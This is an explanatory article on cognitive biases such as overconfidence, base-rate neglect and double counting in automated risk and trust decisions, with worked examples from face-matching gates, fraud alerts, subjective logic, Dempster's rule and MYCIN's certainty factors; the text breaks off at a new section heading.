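# Cognitive biases in machine reasoning and automated decisions about risk and trust

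## Biases, rational rules and the systems that decide

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a normative rule, a standard for forming beliefs and choosing well. Psychologists began cataloguing these biases in people in the 1970s. Software now makes many similar judgements. It estimates how likely a borrower is to default or a message to be fraudulent, and it decides, or helps a person decide, which source or which other system to rely on. If its estimates systematically depart from the rules of probability, the errors do not average out over many cases.

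At a border checkpoint, a camera photographs a traveller, and a face-recognition program compares the picture with the one in the passport chip and reports a match with a probability. The gate can accept the match at once, or an officer can take time to check it again. *Risk, Trust, and Bias* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) analyses decisions of this kind and distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is the probability that a decision-maker assigns to another party or system performing as needed, and trustworthiness is the actual probability that it does so. If the gate software assigns a probability of 0.98 to a match, but only 90 in 100 such matches are right, then trust is 0.98 and trustworthiness is 0.90.

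Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In one example, Lai and colleagues assumed that one traveller in ten is an impostor and that admitting an impostor is ten times as harmful as turning away a genuine traveller. For people born in the 1930s, their face matcher passed 2.08% of impostors and rejected 0.12% of genuine travellers. If turning away a genuine traveller counts as one unit of harm, the risk per traveller is 10 × 0.0208 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0012 × 0.9, or about 0.022 units. False matches account for about 95% of this risk, even though nine travellers in ten are genuine.

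### Rules for belief and choice

Economists usually divide rationality into rational preferences, which obey expected utility theory, and rational beliefs, which obey Bayes' rule. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division. It helps to list coherence and indifference to irrelevant description as further requirements, because experimenters test them separately.

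Probabilities or choices are coherent when they agree with one another. A coherent program that gives "same person" a probability of 0.9 must give "different person" 0.1. Coherence also requires following the conjunction rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called perhaps the simplest law of probability. The rule is that two things together are never more probable than either alone, so "an impostor with a forged passport" cannot be more likely than "an impostor".

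Under expected utility theory, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. If value falls in proportion to the amount lost, a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 is worse than a certain loss of 1, because its expected loss is 2.

Indifference to irrelevant description means that rewording a problem without changing its content should not change the choice. "The matcher is right 97 times in 100" and "the matcher is wrong 3 times in 100" express the same fact, so they should lead to the same action.

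Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 1% of travellers are impostors, and that an alarm sounds for 90% of impostors and 10% of genuine travellers. The 1% is the base rate, or prior, which is the probability that a traveller is an impostor before considering the evidence. Out of 1,000 travellers, 10 are impostors, and 9 of them set off the alarm. Of the 990 genuine travellers, 99 also set it off. The probability that an alarm has caught an impostor is therefore 9 out of 108, or 8.3%. This is the posterior, the probability after considering the evidence.

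The calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alarm is for an impostor than for a genuine traveller, is 0.90/0.10 = 9. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of one in twelve. An estimator that ignored the base rate and started from even odds would give 90%. A second alarm from the same camera usually justifies a factor smaller than nine, so a system that multiplies by nine again counts some of the evidence twice.

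### Coherent and still wrong

None of these rules guarantees that beliefs fit the facts. A program that reports 0.98 for "same person" and 0.02 for "different person" on every traveller is coherent, even if one match in ten is wrong. Calibration is a separate standard, which requires stated confidence to match the share of answers that prove correct.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that coherence is "not enough" and that a person's probability judgements should also fit everything else they believe. Someone who thinks tails becomes more likely the longer a run of heads lasts could assign internally consistent probabilities to every possible sequence of tosses. Those probabilities would still conflict with the ordinary belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that no simple formal procedure can test whether judgements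 fit a person's other beliefs.

Calibration is easier to test. One collects every case with a stated probability of 0.9 and counts how many came true. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people seldom learn from such a count because they don't naturally group events by how probable they seemed. Grouping is easy for a machine because its log holds every probability it has reported. Finding out the outcomes is harder. If the gate admits an impostor without a further check, the mistake may never be discovered, so the missing outcomes cluster among the matches with the highest reported confidence.

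### When to accept without checking

Let *t* be the trust in a match, *C<sub>a</sub>* the cost of accepting a wrong one and *C<sub>v</sub>* the cost of a check. Accepting unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *t*) × *C<sub>a</sub>*. Checking costs *C<sub>v</sub>*, supposing for now that a check catches every error. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *t*) × *C<sub>a</sub>* is less than *C<sub>v</sub>*, which rearranges to

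*t* > 1 − *C<sub>v</sub>*/*C<sub>a</sub>*.

The right-hand side is the verification threshold. Lai and colleagues give the rule in this form and credit it to 1998 work by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman on trust in decision aids.

If a check carries a loss of 1 and a wrong acceptance a loss of 20, the threshold for accepting without a check is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A matcher that outputs 0.98 clears it, so the gate opens. At 0.98, the expected loss from opening is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, well below the loss of 1 from checking. But if the true probability is 0.90, the expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from checking. In that case the rational rule was applied correctly but led to the worse action, because the matcher's probability was too high.

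The opposite error does less harm here. If a matcher reports 0.90 when the true probability is 0.98, it triggers a check with a loss of 1, when acceptance would have had a loss of 0.4. Some errors do no harm. If the matcher reports 0.98 and the true probability is 0.96, both lie above the threshold, so the action is the same. The harm a bias does therefore depends on where the threshold falls as well as on the size of the bias.

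Real checks also miss some wrong matches. If a check catches only a share *d* of them, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 − *C<sub>v</sub>*/(*d* × *C<sub>a</sub>*). In the example, a check that catches half the wrong matches lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, because a weak check is worth running less often.

### The biases first described in people

Most of the vocabulary of cognitive bias comes from a 1974 article by Tversky and Kahneman. They argued that people judge uncertain quantities using a few shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well but sometimes produce severe and systematic errors.

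Overconfidence is stated confidence higher than accuracy warrants. In the studies covered by one review, judges gave ranges that were supposed to miss the true value of an unknown quantity only 2% of the time, but the ranges missed it about 30% of the time. Neither expertise nor scoring schemes that rewarded good calibration eliminated the problem.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards an irrelevant value they saw earlier. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median answer was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Tversky and Kahneman thought people adjusted too little from a starting point, and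 they explained some errors about risk the same way. A complex system fails if any essential part fails, but people start from the small chance that a single part will fail and don't raise their estimate enough.

The form of the question also changed calibration. One group named values they thought the true answer had a 10% chance of lying beyond, which amounts to odds of 9 to 1. A second group received the median values from the first and stated odds for them. The two methods are formally equivalent, yet the second group's median odds were only 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events it had in effect given a probability of 0.10 occurred 24% of the time. The second group was mildly underconfident, giving its events an average probability of 0.34 when 26% of them occurred.

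Base-rate neglect is the failure to give prior probabilities enough weight when specific evidence is available. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Their answers were essentially the same in both conditions, although by Bayes' rule the odds on "engineer" should have differed by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44. Even for a sketch written to contain no useful information, subjects in both conditions gave a probability of 0.5, whereas subjects who received no sketch gave the base rate correctly.

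The conjunction fallacy is the judgement that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, from 1983, subjects read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Of 142 people, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Bini and colleagues reproduce a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between an even chance of another $1,000 and a sure $500. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. When the initial gift is included, both questions offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most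 people took the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

Confirmation bias and the sunk-cost effect are not on the 1974 list. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give extra weight to, evidence that supports a belief already held. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff proposed in 1980 that it explains overconfidence, because people who have picked an answer then look for reasons to support it. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to let money or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered influence the next decision. Expected utility depends only on future consequences, so an agency that keeps a failing face matcher because it was expensive to buy is not following the expected-utility rule.

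### Are they errors?

The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) replied in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most of these results violate no law of probability. Many statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency. On that view, a person's confidence in a single answer is not a probability, so it cannot be too high. Others treat probability as personal belief but require only that a person's beliefs be coherent. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of that school, wrote that "no experience can prove him right, or wrong" of a person who assigns a probability to a particular event.

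Gigerenzer backed the argument with experiments that posed the same problems as frequencies. Subjects estimated how many of their last 50 answers were right, or how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers. The medical problem in the table resembles the checkpoint alarm. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it has a 5% false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives about a 2% chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. When 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School tried the original version, almost half said 95%.

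| Measure reported by Gigerenzer | Question about a single case | Question about frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Judged minus actual share of correct answers, two experiments | +0.15 and +0.16 | −0.01 and −0.04 |
| People who broke the conjunction rule, two experiments | 91% and 83% | 22% and 17% |
| People who gave the Bayesian answer to the medical problem | 12% | 76% |

These effects are large, but "disappear" is too strong a word for violations of the conjunction rule, which about one person in five still broke. In the confidence experiment, participants' probabilities of being right averaged 0.67 over 50 questions, which implies 33 or 34 correct answers, but they estimated about 26. If single events can have probabilities, those two judgments are incoherent, so the experiment replaced a calibration error with a coherence error.

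The objection also concerns hidden assumptions. A base rate is relevant only if the case is a random draw from the population it describes, and patients who see a doctor are not a random sample of the public. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let subjects draw the engineer and lawyer sketches from an urn themselves, their answers were closer to Bayes' rule than to neglect of the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky defended their norms in 1996, and Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that they had misdescribed him. He said that he objected to "unnecessarily narrow norms" and had never simply claimed that frequencies abolish every illusion.

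Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, confined it to "small worlds" in which the decision-maker knows every possible state and consequence. Outside such worlds, Gigerenzer argues, simple heuristics are often the better guide. He adds that the choice of words can convey information. An engineer who volunteers that a matcher is wrong 3 times in 100 may be hinting that others do better, and a listener who grows wary is responding to that information. He also reports that he, Arkes and Hertwig searched more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences and found no evidence that anyone had lost money because of them in the way theory predicts. A search of over a thousand articles on other supposed biases found no evidence of material harm either.

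Some of these points apply to automated decisions more than others. The distinction between single cases and frequencies matters much less at a gate that handles thousands of travellers, because the operator wants to know how many of the matches reported at 0.98 are right. The sampling objection still applies. A base rate of 1% for the whole queue is the wrong prior for a traveller whom an officer has already singled out, and a test that gives a system a base rate without specifying where the case came from doesn't determine the correct answer. The point about wording also applies, because an experiment on framing has to rule out the possibility that the new wording gave the system new information. Savage's limit matters too, since a checkpoint with two outcomes and known losses is close to a small world, while a method of forgery that nobody has seen yet is outside it.

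The missing evidence of harm is less reassuring for machines than for people, because people can notice a bad run and stop. A gate that applies a fixed threshold to an inflated number repeats the mistake with every traveller, and each repetition wastes 1 unit on average, using the figures given earlier. The subjects' response to the wheel of fortune is hard to explain as sensible, since they watched the number come up by chance.

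### What counts as a counterpart

Three kinds of automated system make these judgements. Some combine evidence using a rule that a designer wrote, which is called evidence fusion when the reports come from several sources. Lai and colleagues survey networks that do this. Some store a single probability for each event, others store intervals or sets of probabilities, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives each event a lower figure (belief) and an upper one (plausibility). Trained classifiers, such as the face matcher, learn from labelled examples to assign each input a category and a score. Language models are trained to predict and produce text, and people now use them to make estimates, judge other systems' work and act as agents. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

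A machine has the counterpart of a human bias when it departs from the same rule in the same way, even if the causes differ. A person may neglect a base rate because they judge by resemblance, while a classifier may neglect it because its developers trained it on equal numbers of impostors and genuine travellers, which built a prior of one half into its scores. Both would give the alarm a 90% chance of being correct, when the right figure is 8.3%. The remedies differ because one line of arithmetic can correct the classifier's prior.

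*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, similarly defines biases as systematic, reproducible deviations from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. Bini and colleagues classify language models' answers as rational, human-like (matching the majority error in people) or neither. Only a human-like answer suggests that a model's bias has a human counterpart. A model that regularly errs in a different direction is also biased, but research on human biases offers little help in predicting that bias.

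"Bias" can also mean the unfair treatment of groups of people, and the two meanings overlap in the sources. Using a standard collection of 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people, Lai and colleagues found that the accuracy of face recognition differed by 17.65% between people born in the 1920s and people born in the 1980s. Such a gap raises a question of fairness, but it breaks no rule of probability if the matcher reports lower confidence for the group it recognises less well. If it reports 0.98 for everyone, it is overconfident about that group, and the verification threshold will let through more of its errors. Huang and colleagues mix the two meanings in what they call social biases. The test for these is whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a score on it is mainly evidence about stereotyping rather than about how the model handles anchors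 or base rates.

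## Theory: how systems that combine evidence become too sure

A rule for combining evidence is a formula, so anyone can work out on paper what happens when one of its assumptions is false. The important assumption for overconfidence is independence, meaning that each report carries its own information. A program that multiplies or adds reports together on this assumption will count the same evidence several times if some reports repeat others.

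### One alert, three databases

Suppose a bank's fraud detector has the same figures as the checkpoint alarm: 1% of payments are fraudulent, and it flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. One alert, with its likelihood ratio of 9, raises the probability of fraud to 8.3%. Now suppose the detector's vendor copies each alert into three databases and the bank's software reads all three. If the software treats the entries as independent, it multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The posterior odds become 729 to 99, a probability of 88%, although only one in twelve flagged payments is fraudulent. A fourth copy would raise the probability to 98.5%, above the 0.95 threshold in the checkpoint example.

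The correct calculation measures how much a second entry adds once the first is known. The second entry's likelihood ratio is its probability given fraud and the first entry, divided by its probability given an honest payment and the first entry. If the second entry is an exact copy of the first, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 8.3%.

Even partial copying makes a second alert much weaker evidence. Suppose the second database copies the first half the time and otherwise runs its own, equally good detector. After a first alert, the probability of a second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the payment is fraudulent and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is honest. The second alert therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by only 1.7, and the two alerts together give a 13.6% probability of fraud, compared with 45% if they are assumed to be independent. If the database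 copies only one time in ten, the second alert still multiplies the odds by just 4.8, compared with 9 if it never copies.

Repetition also exaggerates reassuring evidence. The absence of an alert has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which correctly lowers the probability of fraud to about 0.11%. Treating three copies of this result as independent evidence lowers it to 0.0014%.

A program can also count the base rate twice. Suppose two detectors are independent and each reports a posterior of 8.3%, or odds of 1 to 11. Multiplying these odds gives 1 to 121, or 0.8%, so two alerts lower the estimate below the 1% base rate. Each posterior already includes that base rate, and counting it only once gives the correct answer, 45%. Detectors should instead report likelihood ratios, and the program should apply the base rate once. This takes no extra work if the designer plans for it early.

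### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier applies the independence assumption to all its evidence. A naive Bayes fraud filter learns how often each word occurs in fraudulent and in honest messages, then multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the words in a new message. But "account" and "suspended" often appear together, so the second word adds less evidence than its ratio implies. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, Heckerman calls the method by its older name, "idiot Bayes", and recalls that builders of early medical programs adopted its often inaccurate assumptions because they made the work practical.

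Such a filter can sort messages well and still report bad probabilities. Suppose its words come in groups of three that always appear together, so the filter cubes every likelihood ratio. With even prior odds, a message whose true odds of fraud are 3 to 1 gets odds of 27 to 1, and its probability rises from 75% to 96%. A message with true odds of 1 to 3 gets 1 to 27, and its probability falls from 25% to under 4%. Both probabilities stay on the correct side of 50%, so a test that counts only correct labels would miss the error. But the first message would now cross a decision threshold of 95%. When the prior odds are uneven, repetition can also change the label, as it did with the bank's alert.

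The simplest fix is to merge words that tend to appear together, but this loses any small differences between them. A belief network keeps more information. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Heckerman takes an example from Henrion about the Chernobyl disaster, in which radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died. A listener who learns that all three reports came from one telephone interview should become less sure that this is true. In a belief network, the interview is a single item with arrows to the three reports, so another report based on it adds little evidence. This requires somebody to know about the interview and draw the arrows.

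### Opinions about trust

Jøsang devised subjective logic, a calculus for trust, in 1996. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2016) recalls that he needed a formal representation of trust for a doctoral project and found no adequate model. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still includes the calculus among ways to model trust between users, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to trust in neural networks.

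Subjective logic replaces a single probability with an opinion made up of belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three add up to 1. An opinion with *u* = 1 means that there is no evidence at all, whereas *b* = *d* = 0.5 means that a great deal of evidence is evenly split. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, set out the standard conversion from *p* good reports and *n* bad ones:

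*b* = *p*/(*p* + *n* + 2), *d* = *n*/(*p* + *n* + 2), *u* = 2/(*p* + *n* + 2).

The resulting trust is *b* + *a* × *u*, so the base rate fills whatever gap the evidence leaves.

A purchasing program, for example, must decide whether to accept a supplier's goods without inspecting them. One witness has seen eight good deliveries and no bad ones, so belief is 8/10 and uncertainty is 2/10. With a base rate of 0.5, trust is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90. If the verification threshold is 0.95, the program inspects the goods.

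Now three recommenders each pass on what that witness told them, and the program combines their opinions by cumulative fusion, also called the consensus operator. For opinions 1 and 2 the rule is

*b* = (*b*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>)/(*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>), *u* = *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>/(*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>).

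The formula just adds up the reports behind the two opinions. Eight deliveries are counted as 24, so belief rises to 24/26 and trust reaches 0.96. The program skips the inspection after eight deliveries, though it would have needed 19 separate good ones to pass 0.95. Škorić and colleagues proved that fusing an opinion with itself *n* times multiplies the evidence behind it by *n*. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends towards zero as more opinions come in, and the formula does not distinguish new opinions from old ones.

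With a mixed record, counting the same evidence repeatedly distorts uncertainty more than trust. Six good deliveries and two bad ones give a trust of 0.70. Counting them three times raises it only to 0.73, and further repetition cannot raise it above 0.75, the share of good deliveries. But uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.08 after three counts. A program that uses uncertainty to decide whether to look for more evidence would stop looking too early.

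### Recommenders in a network

A system seldom trusts its recommenders completely, so subjective logic has a second operation, discounting, that gives their reports less weight. It multiplies the recommender's belief and disbelief by the system's own belief in the recommender and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If the program's belief in each recommender is 0.9, one recommendation gives a trust of 0.86. Three copies give 0.943, just short of the threshold, and four give 0.956. Discounting delays the error but doesn't prevent it, because each copy still counts as separate evidence, only with less weight.

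Discounting can itself cause double counting. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob runs two independent tests of the medicinal qualities of chocolate, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. Alice has belief 0.6, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.3 about Bob as a source. She can discount each day's opinion and then fuse them, or fuse them first and discount the result. Intuitively, the order should not matter, but discounting first leaves her with an uncertainty of 0.345, while fusing first leaves her with 0.449. When she discounts first, her opinion of Bob enters the calculation twice and acts as extra evidence about chocolate.

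The standard remedy is to rewrite the network so that each link appears only once in the formula. In Alice's case, that means fusing first. But Škorić and colleagues show that some networks have no such form, including ones with loops, where two users rate each other. The usual advice is then to delete links until a valid form exists, which discards information about trust.

Their own remedy is a new discounting rule that scales down the amount of evidence behind an opinion, so Monday's and Tuesday's tests give the same total in either order and the network can keep all of its links. This removes the double counting caused by the old formula, but it doesn't help when three recommenders present one witness's deliveries as their own experience, because nothing in their reports shows the overlap.

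The calculation requires observations to be independent given the supplier's true reliability. Two deliveries on different days may meet this condition, but two accounts of the same delivery do not. Škorić and colleagues instead call two observations independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Taken literally, their definition would exclude most useful evidence, because a good delivery raises the probability that the supplier is reliable and hence that the next delivery will be good.

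### Fusing sources that may overlap

If a designer suspects that sources overlap, averaging fusion is the easiest alternative. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) distinguishes cumulative fusion, which adds the evidence from all sources, from averaging fusion, which takes the mean. If three sources report the same eight good deliveries, the average is eight and trust stays at 0.90.

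Averaging understates trust when the sources are in fact separate. Three witnesses who each saw a different set of eight deliveries justify a trust of 0.96, but averaging still gives 0.90. At the checkpoint's costs of 1 and 20, the program then pays 1 for an inspection when accepting would have carried an expected loss of about 0.8. Averaging in ignorant sources lowers trust further. If two of three recommenders know nothing about the supplier, the mean falls to 2.7 deliveries and trust to 0.79, even though nobody has said anything bad about the supplier.

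| Method | One witness heard three times | Three separate witnesses | What it requires or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion | 0.96 (too high) | 0.96 | Requires independent sources |
| Averaging fusion | 0.90 | 0.90 (too low) | Loses the weight of real agreement |
| Tracking of sources | 0.90 | 0.96 | Requires every report to carry its origin |

Tracking gives the right answer in both cases. Each delivery gets an identifier, recommenders pass the identifiers along, and the program counts each delivery once. This keeps all the evidence about the supplier, but recommenders have to disclose where they got their information, and they may have commercial or privacy reasons not to. Tracking also fails if somebody removes the identifiers, or if two people record the same delivery under different identifiers.

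Suppose two radar stations estimate the distance to a ship, each with an error variance (the average squared error) of 4. The average of the two readings has a variance of 2 + 2*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The usual formula assumes that *r* is 0 and gives a variance of 2. If both stations share the same faulty clock and *r* is 1, the true variance is 4, twice the calculated figure. Engineers who combine sensor readings often use covariance intersection, a method designed for cases where the correlation is unknown.

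Covariance intersection multiplies each source's precision by a weight and adds the results. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the weights add up to 1. Here the method yields ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼ = ¼, or a variance of 4, which is safe whatever the correlation. The second reading brings no gain when there is a single quantity and the sources are equally good, but it can help when there are several quantities. If one station has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and the other has the reverse, equal weights give 1.8 in both directions. Fusion that assumes independence would give 0.9. The guarantee holds only if each station's stated variance is accurate.

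The same idea works for the fraud alerts. Giving each of three entries a weight of one third means taking the cube root of each likelihood ratio, and the product of the three cube roots is 9. The probability stays at 8.3%, and it would stay there even if three separate detectors had raised the alarm. *PaTAS* bases the choice between fusion rules on whether the sources are correlated or independent, which is sensible but requires the designer to know beforehand which they are.

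### Two doctors and a tumour

Combining sources that disagree can also produce overconfidence. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a source can assign portions of belief, called masses, to single possibilities or to sets of them. A doctor can put a mass of 0.3 on "meningitis or concussion" without dividing it between the two. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one with each mass from the other and assigning the product to the possibilities the two sets share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses to sum to 1.

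Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, constructed a case in which this goes badly wrong. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) illustrates it with two doctors. One gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The only diagnosis they share is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Rescaling gives the tumour 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the rule makes certain a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

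Defenders of the rule reply that it assumes fully reliable sources, and two fully reliable doctors could not contradict each other like this. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes the usual practice of discounting each source for its reliability before combining them. If the analyst moves a tenth of each doctor's belief to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, leaving 0.05 uncommitted. This small discount removes the paradox, but the analyst still has to estimate how reliable the doctors are.

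Another reply is to change how the conflict is handled. The unnormalised version of the rule skips the rescaling and assigns 0.9999 to contradiction. This is a clear warning, but it gives a physician no diagnosis to act on. Dubois and Prade's rule, one of several that *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* compares, assigns each conflicting product to the pair of diagnoses in dispute, so "meningitis or concussion" receives 0.98. This seems the most natural reading of the two reports, but it provides no basis for choosing between the two diagnoses.

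The strongest reply is that Bayes' rule does the same thing. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did so for meningitis. If we treat the doctors' figures as likelihoods and start from equal priors, meningitis gets 0.99 × 0 = 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 = 0, and the tumour gets 0.0001, so the tumour is again certain. If each doctor had instead given the diagnosis they ruled out a probability of 0.001, taken from the one they favoured, the tumour would end up at about 5% and the other two at about 48% each. The zeros cause the paradox, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

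Critics do not accept that this settles the matter. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that both doctors may be equally reliable, in which case a better rule is needed. *DSmT* rejects a defence by Haenni because it solves a modified version of Zadeh's example and leaves the original unsolved. The same objection could be made to replacing the zeros. But anyone who reports a zero is claiming that no evidence could change their mind, and a physician would hardly mean that. Under either theory, the practical lesson for a designer is to keep exact zeros out of the inputs and to log the amount of conflict before any rescaling hides it.

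Dempster's rule also treats copies of the same source as separate evidence. If a source assigns 0.5 to fraud and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, combining three copies of it raises the belief in fraud to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

That last formula was already at work in one of the best-known early expert systems. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, stored its knowledge as several hundred if–then rules. Each rule carried a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which recorded how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors as

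*CF* = *CF*<sub>1</sub> + *CF*<sub>2</sub> − *CF*<sub>1</sub>*CF*<sub>2</sub>.

When one rule's conclusion was the next rule's evidence, MYCIN multiplied the two rules' factors. Heckerman illustrates this with Mr Holmes, whose neighbours telephone to say his burglar alarm is ringing. A call from Watson, a practical joker, supports "alarm" with a factor of 0.5, and a call from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons supports it with 0.9. Together the calls give 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the factor for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

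MYCIN's designers meant this as an alternative to probability, but *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) showed that it was probability with a built-in assumption of independence. A supporting factor can be written as 1 − 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the likelihood ratio. Watson's 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2, Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to 10, and the combined 0.95 to their product, 20. MYCIN's formula therefore multiplies likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both given the conclusion and given its negation. The bank's alert, with a ratio of 9, has a factor of 8/9, or 0.89. Three copies give 0.9986, which corresponds to the same ratio of 729 as before.

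Independence given the negation is a stricter requirement than that of naive Bayes, and it is almost impossible to meet with three or more possible diagnoses. Suppose that organisms A, B and C are equally likely causes of an infection. Two tests each have a 0.9 probability of being positive if the cause is A or B, and 0.1 if it is C, and their results are independent given each organism. If the cause is not A, one positive result makes B more likely than C, and so makes a second positive more likely. Two positives together have a true likelihood ratio of 2.0 for A, but multiplying their separate ratios of 1.8 gives 3.2. This puts the probability of A at 62% when it should be 50%. The same calculation gives 62% for B, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive diagnoses add up to 124%.

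The original definition of certainty factors also had the defect that the result depended on the order in which evidence was applied. Heckerman started from a probability of 0.4 and applied a factor of 0.7 for supporting evidence and a factor of −0.5 for opposing evidence. The final probability is 0.41 if the supporting evidence is applied first and 0.76 if the opposing evidence is applied first.

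MYCIN's scheme can also go wrong without any copying. Mr Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and the radio reports one. In MYCIN's scheme, the news raises belief in an earthquake, which raises belief in the alarm, which raises belief in a burglary. The news should instead lower belief in a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Heckerman supplies a belief network for the case with a prior of one burglary in 10,000. Calculating from its tables gives a 0.16% probability of burglary after the two calls, which falls to 0.06% after the newscast. A user who read the earlier factor of 0.94 as a 94% chance of burglary would therefore be badly wrong. They would be neglecting the base rate, since the factor measures only the change in belief.

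An expert has to supply twelve probabilities for the network, whereas MYCIN's scheme needs five factors. Even so, Edward Shortliffe, who had created certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, later joined Heckerman in recommending belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, they conclude that these networks overcome many of the older model's limitations.

### How often the assumption fails in use

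MYCIN's developers knew about most of these problems and kept the formula. Their 1984 chapter, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, shows that combined factors climb quickly towards 1 however weak the individual rules are. For example, ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89. But the chapter reports that this potential problem "never became serious" in the treatment of infections.

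Their explanation is that MYCIN seldom used the formula, because a single rule often settled a conclusion and the chains of rules were short. In 1979 Clancey and Cooper tested how much the exact factors mattered by rounding them to coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. With five steps between 0 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With two steps, so that every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug covers many organisms, so an inflated or misplaced certainty often led to the same prescription. But according to the chapter, a program that had to name the single best diagnosis might have done worse. The test also did not change the dependence between pieces of evidence, so it measured the effect of imprecise factors more than that of double counting.

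*A Formal Analysis of Trust Operations* (Muller, 2013) describes trust computations derived from probability theory as "undoubtedly true under the assumptions", and the same holds for every result above. If three databases hold copies of one alert and the software multiplies their ratios, the result must be 88%. But a bank can't use the algebra to find out how many of its databases hold copies. For a long time there was little evidence on that point. Lance Kaplan, who wrote the foreword to Jøsang's 2016 book and sides with the Bayesians, knew of no statistical verification of belief theories and remarked that their supporters usually argue from anecdotal examples.

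The bank can investigate the overlap by tracing each entry to its origin, which is slow and sometimes impossible. It can also check its software's calibration. If about 8% of the payments rated at 88% turned out to be fraudulent, the bank would know the ratings were inflated, even if it didn't know which database had copied which.

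## Theory: how inference procedures anchor and confirm themselves

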